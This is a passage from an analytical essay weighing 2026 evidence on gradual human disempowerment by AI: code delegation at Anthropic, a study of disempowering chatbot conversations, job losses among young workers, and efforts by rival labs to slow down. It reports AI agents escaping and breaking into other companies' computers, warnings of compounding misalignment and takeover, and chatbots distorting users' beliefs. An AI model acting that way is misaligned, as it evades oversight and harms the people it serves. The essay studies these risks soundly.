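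If people lose influence while such systems are in use, misalignment may be the cause, and if they keep it, the systems may not yet be capable enough to take it from them. Events so far can therefore test only individual premises, such as whether rivals can agree to slow down.

### Doing the work and holding the authority

Anthropic said that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 90 per cent of the company's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). That is a large amount of delegated work, but it is less than 90 per cent of all the company's work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) said that Anthropic reported in August that Claude was writing a "large majority" of new code, but did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. If human time were the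 only limit on research speed, a speed-up of less than two times would mean that AI had taken over less than half of the work.

Doing work is also different from having authority over it. The cement directors have never run a kiln, and nobody thinks they lack power for that reason. They have authority if they can reject what the people or machines below them produce without serious harm to the company. The share of code that Claude writes therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic's engineers still have authority. To find that out, one would need to know how much of Claude's code they read, how often they reject it, and how long the company could manage without it.

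One of Anthropic's internal experiments tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing the next step is a decision and not just labour, but choosing well doesn't give Claude the power to impose its choices.

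People outside the laboratories also delegate a lot. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research on roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, and in more than half of them people handed over a consequential task. A conversation seldom shows whether the person checked the result afterwards.

This evidence is consistent with both positions. Kulveit and colleagues predicted that companies would hand more and more to AI. Greenblatt never disputed that and asked only who would get to spend the profits. Evidence that managers had tried and failed to take work back from an obedient system would favour the pessimists.

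Delegation matters most when AI helps to build its own successors. Anthropic warned in a report on that possibility, covered by The Decoder, that rare cases of misalignment could compound, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lost control. Christiano had acknowledged in 2018 that an aligned system might build an unaligned one by mistake. Anthropic's warning is a forecast. It describes people losing control because the AI stops being aligned, which is closer to Davidson's account than to the 2025 paper's.

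### One and a half million conversations

The largest measurement of disempowerment so far concerns individuals. Two Anthropic researchers, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, carried out *Who's in Charge* with Douglas and Duvenaud, both co-authors of the 2025 paper. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025 and looked for three kinds of risk:

- **Distorted beliefs.** The AI might confirm a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them.
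- **Distorted value judgements.** The user lets the AI decide what is right, or whether someone is a good person.
- **Distorted actions.** The AI makes personal decisions for the user, for example by writing every message to a romantic partner.

A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The ratings mostly measure *potential* disempowerment, because a conversation rarely shows a person's values or what they did next.

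| What the study looked for | How often it occurred |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had actually acted on a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually taken an action at odds with their values | 0.018% |
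| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software | Below 1% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Some users regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Actual harm is probably more common than the table shows, since people who regret taking advice may never tell the chatbot.

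The ratings are fairly rough. Over 95 per cent fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

Even perfect ratings would not measure the loss at issue in this debate, because someone can depend on a chatbot for every text message and still live in a country whose voters firmly control the government. The study itself describes the loss in the 2025 paper as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the kind it rates.

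Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. The optimists' argument relies on people wanting advisers who tell them uncomfortable truths, and Byrnes had doubted that enough people would. The finding gives his doubt limited support, because a thumbs-up at the end of a chat is not a considered choice of adviser. Someone deciding who should look after their savings might be much more careful.

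### Fewer jobs for the young

According to the argument from lost leverage, people have power partly because others need their work, so a fall in demand for that work might be an early sign of disempowerment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such a fall in American payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

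The 19 per cent figure is a relative gap between two groups of occupations, not a 19 per cent fall in jobs. In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that since November 2022 young people's employment has fallen by about 11 per cent in the most exposed occupations and risen by about 10 per cent in the others. This leaves the first group about 19 per cent behind the second (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), and nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

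It is unclear how much of this AI caused. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and the gap remains when technology firms are excluded, which both suggest that AI contributed. But the gap shrinks after accounting for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

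If AI did cause most of it, employers seem to have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, as Drago and Laine predicted for the first stage of their "intelligence curse". Graduates who can't find work have lost some bargaining power, but that doesn't mean workers in general have. Base pay has changed little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment has grown among experienced workers in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice. If fewer juniors are learning those jobs, the people who already know them may be able to demand more for a while. A strike by the cement company's older kiln workers, for example, would still shut the plant even if the company had stopped hiring trainees.

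Payroll data don't show whether a government has begun to neglect people whose taxes it no longer needs. Much larger job losses wouldn't settle the dispute either, because Greenblatt and Davidson both accept that people may stop earning wages. Evidence of how states and owners treat people whose work has lost its value would help to settle it.

### Can warned rivals slow down?

Shulman argued in 2021 that a few powerful governments would coordinate to prevent a disaster if honest AI advisers warned them of it. The events of 2026 are the best evidence so far of how rivals respond to warnings, although these warnings came from people rather than AI advisers and went to companies as well as governments.

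On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying that AI development might at some point speed up so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

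Amodei went further on 12 September by calling for an immediate slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. These companies rarely agree, and their agreement here counts against the view that competitors can't even admit they would like to stop racing.

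Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an agreement with authoritarian governments. A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic did. The second faces a legal obstacle because some kinds of agreement between competitors would need government support. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had already warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Critch named the same obstacle in 2021, when Christiano asked why loyal AI chief executives wouldn't negotiate a truce, and events on this point have gone roughly as Critch expected.

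At the end of September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The United States has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far short of a joint limit.

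In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation including speed limits on AI's role in developing further AI. He still considered a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Pessimists have always expected this argument from competition, but he also thinks that AI can be built safely and that its benefits are worth having.

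Others doubt that the companies should set the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits the one in the lead.

So far, Shulman has been right that frightened rivals would quickly start talking. It is not yet known whether they will accept a real loss for the sake of an agreement. The danger that prompted them to talk, rogue agents breaking into other companies' computers, was also sudden and easy to picture. A slow decline in human influence involves no such incident, so even a successful slowdown in 2027 would be only weak evidence that people could coordinate against it.

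### Would people give up power on purpose?

Critch's later forecasts and Krueger's argument with Davidson both raised the possibility that people would hand over control willingly. This became a public quarrel in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It also cited Amodei's past remarks, including his statement in a February interview that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". It noted that he had also spoken of many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine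 human oversight.

Executives at rival companies had been speaking up for human control. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI and that OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He accused Axios of conflating letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. He also complained that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without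 actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Axios stood by its report.

Taken at face value, the quarrel supports Davidson's expectation that powerful people will want to keep their power, since no chief executive in it defended a handover of government. But they were all speaking during a public backlash against AI, when defending one would have hurt them. The reported views of Anthropic's staff suggest the opposite and resemble what Teslo heard in San Francisco. Nobody has measured how common such views are or whether the people who hold them could act on them.

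Amodei's distinction is reasonable and clear enough for a car or a parliament, but it is less clear for the cases in between, which matter most for gradual disempowerment. Reading a contract is a task, and so is deciding one person's claim for a disability benefit. A ministry could hand over every such claim, one category at a time, without anyone proposing that AI should govern, and after ten years it might have no official left who knew how to decide one. Amodei would keep people supervising the development of new AI and would consider slowing or stopping uses that threaten severe job losses, but neither of these limits on automating tasks would obviously apply to the ministry.
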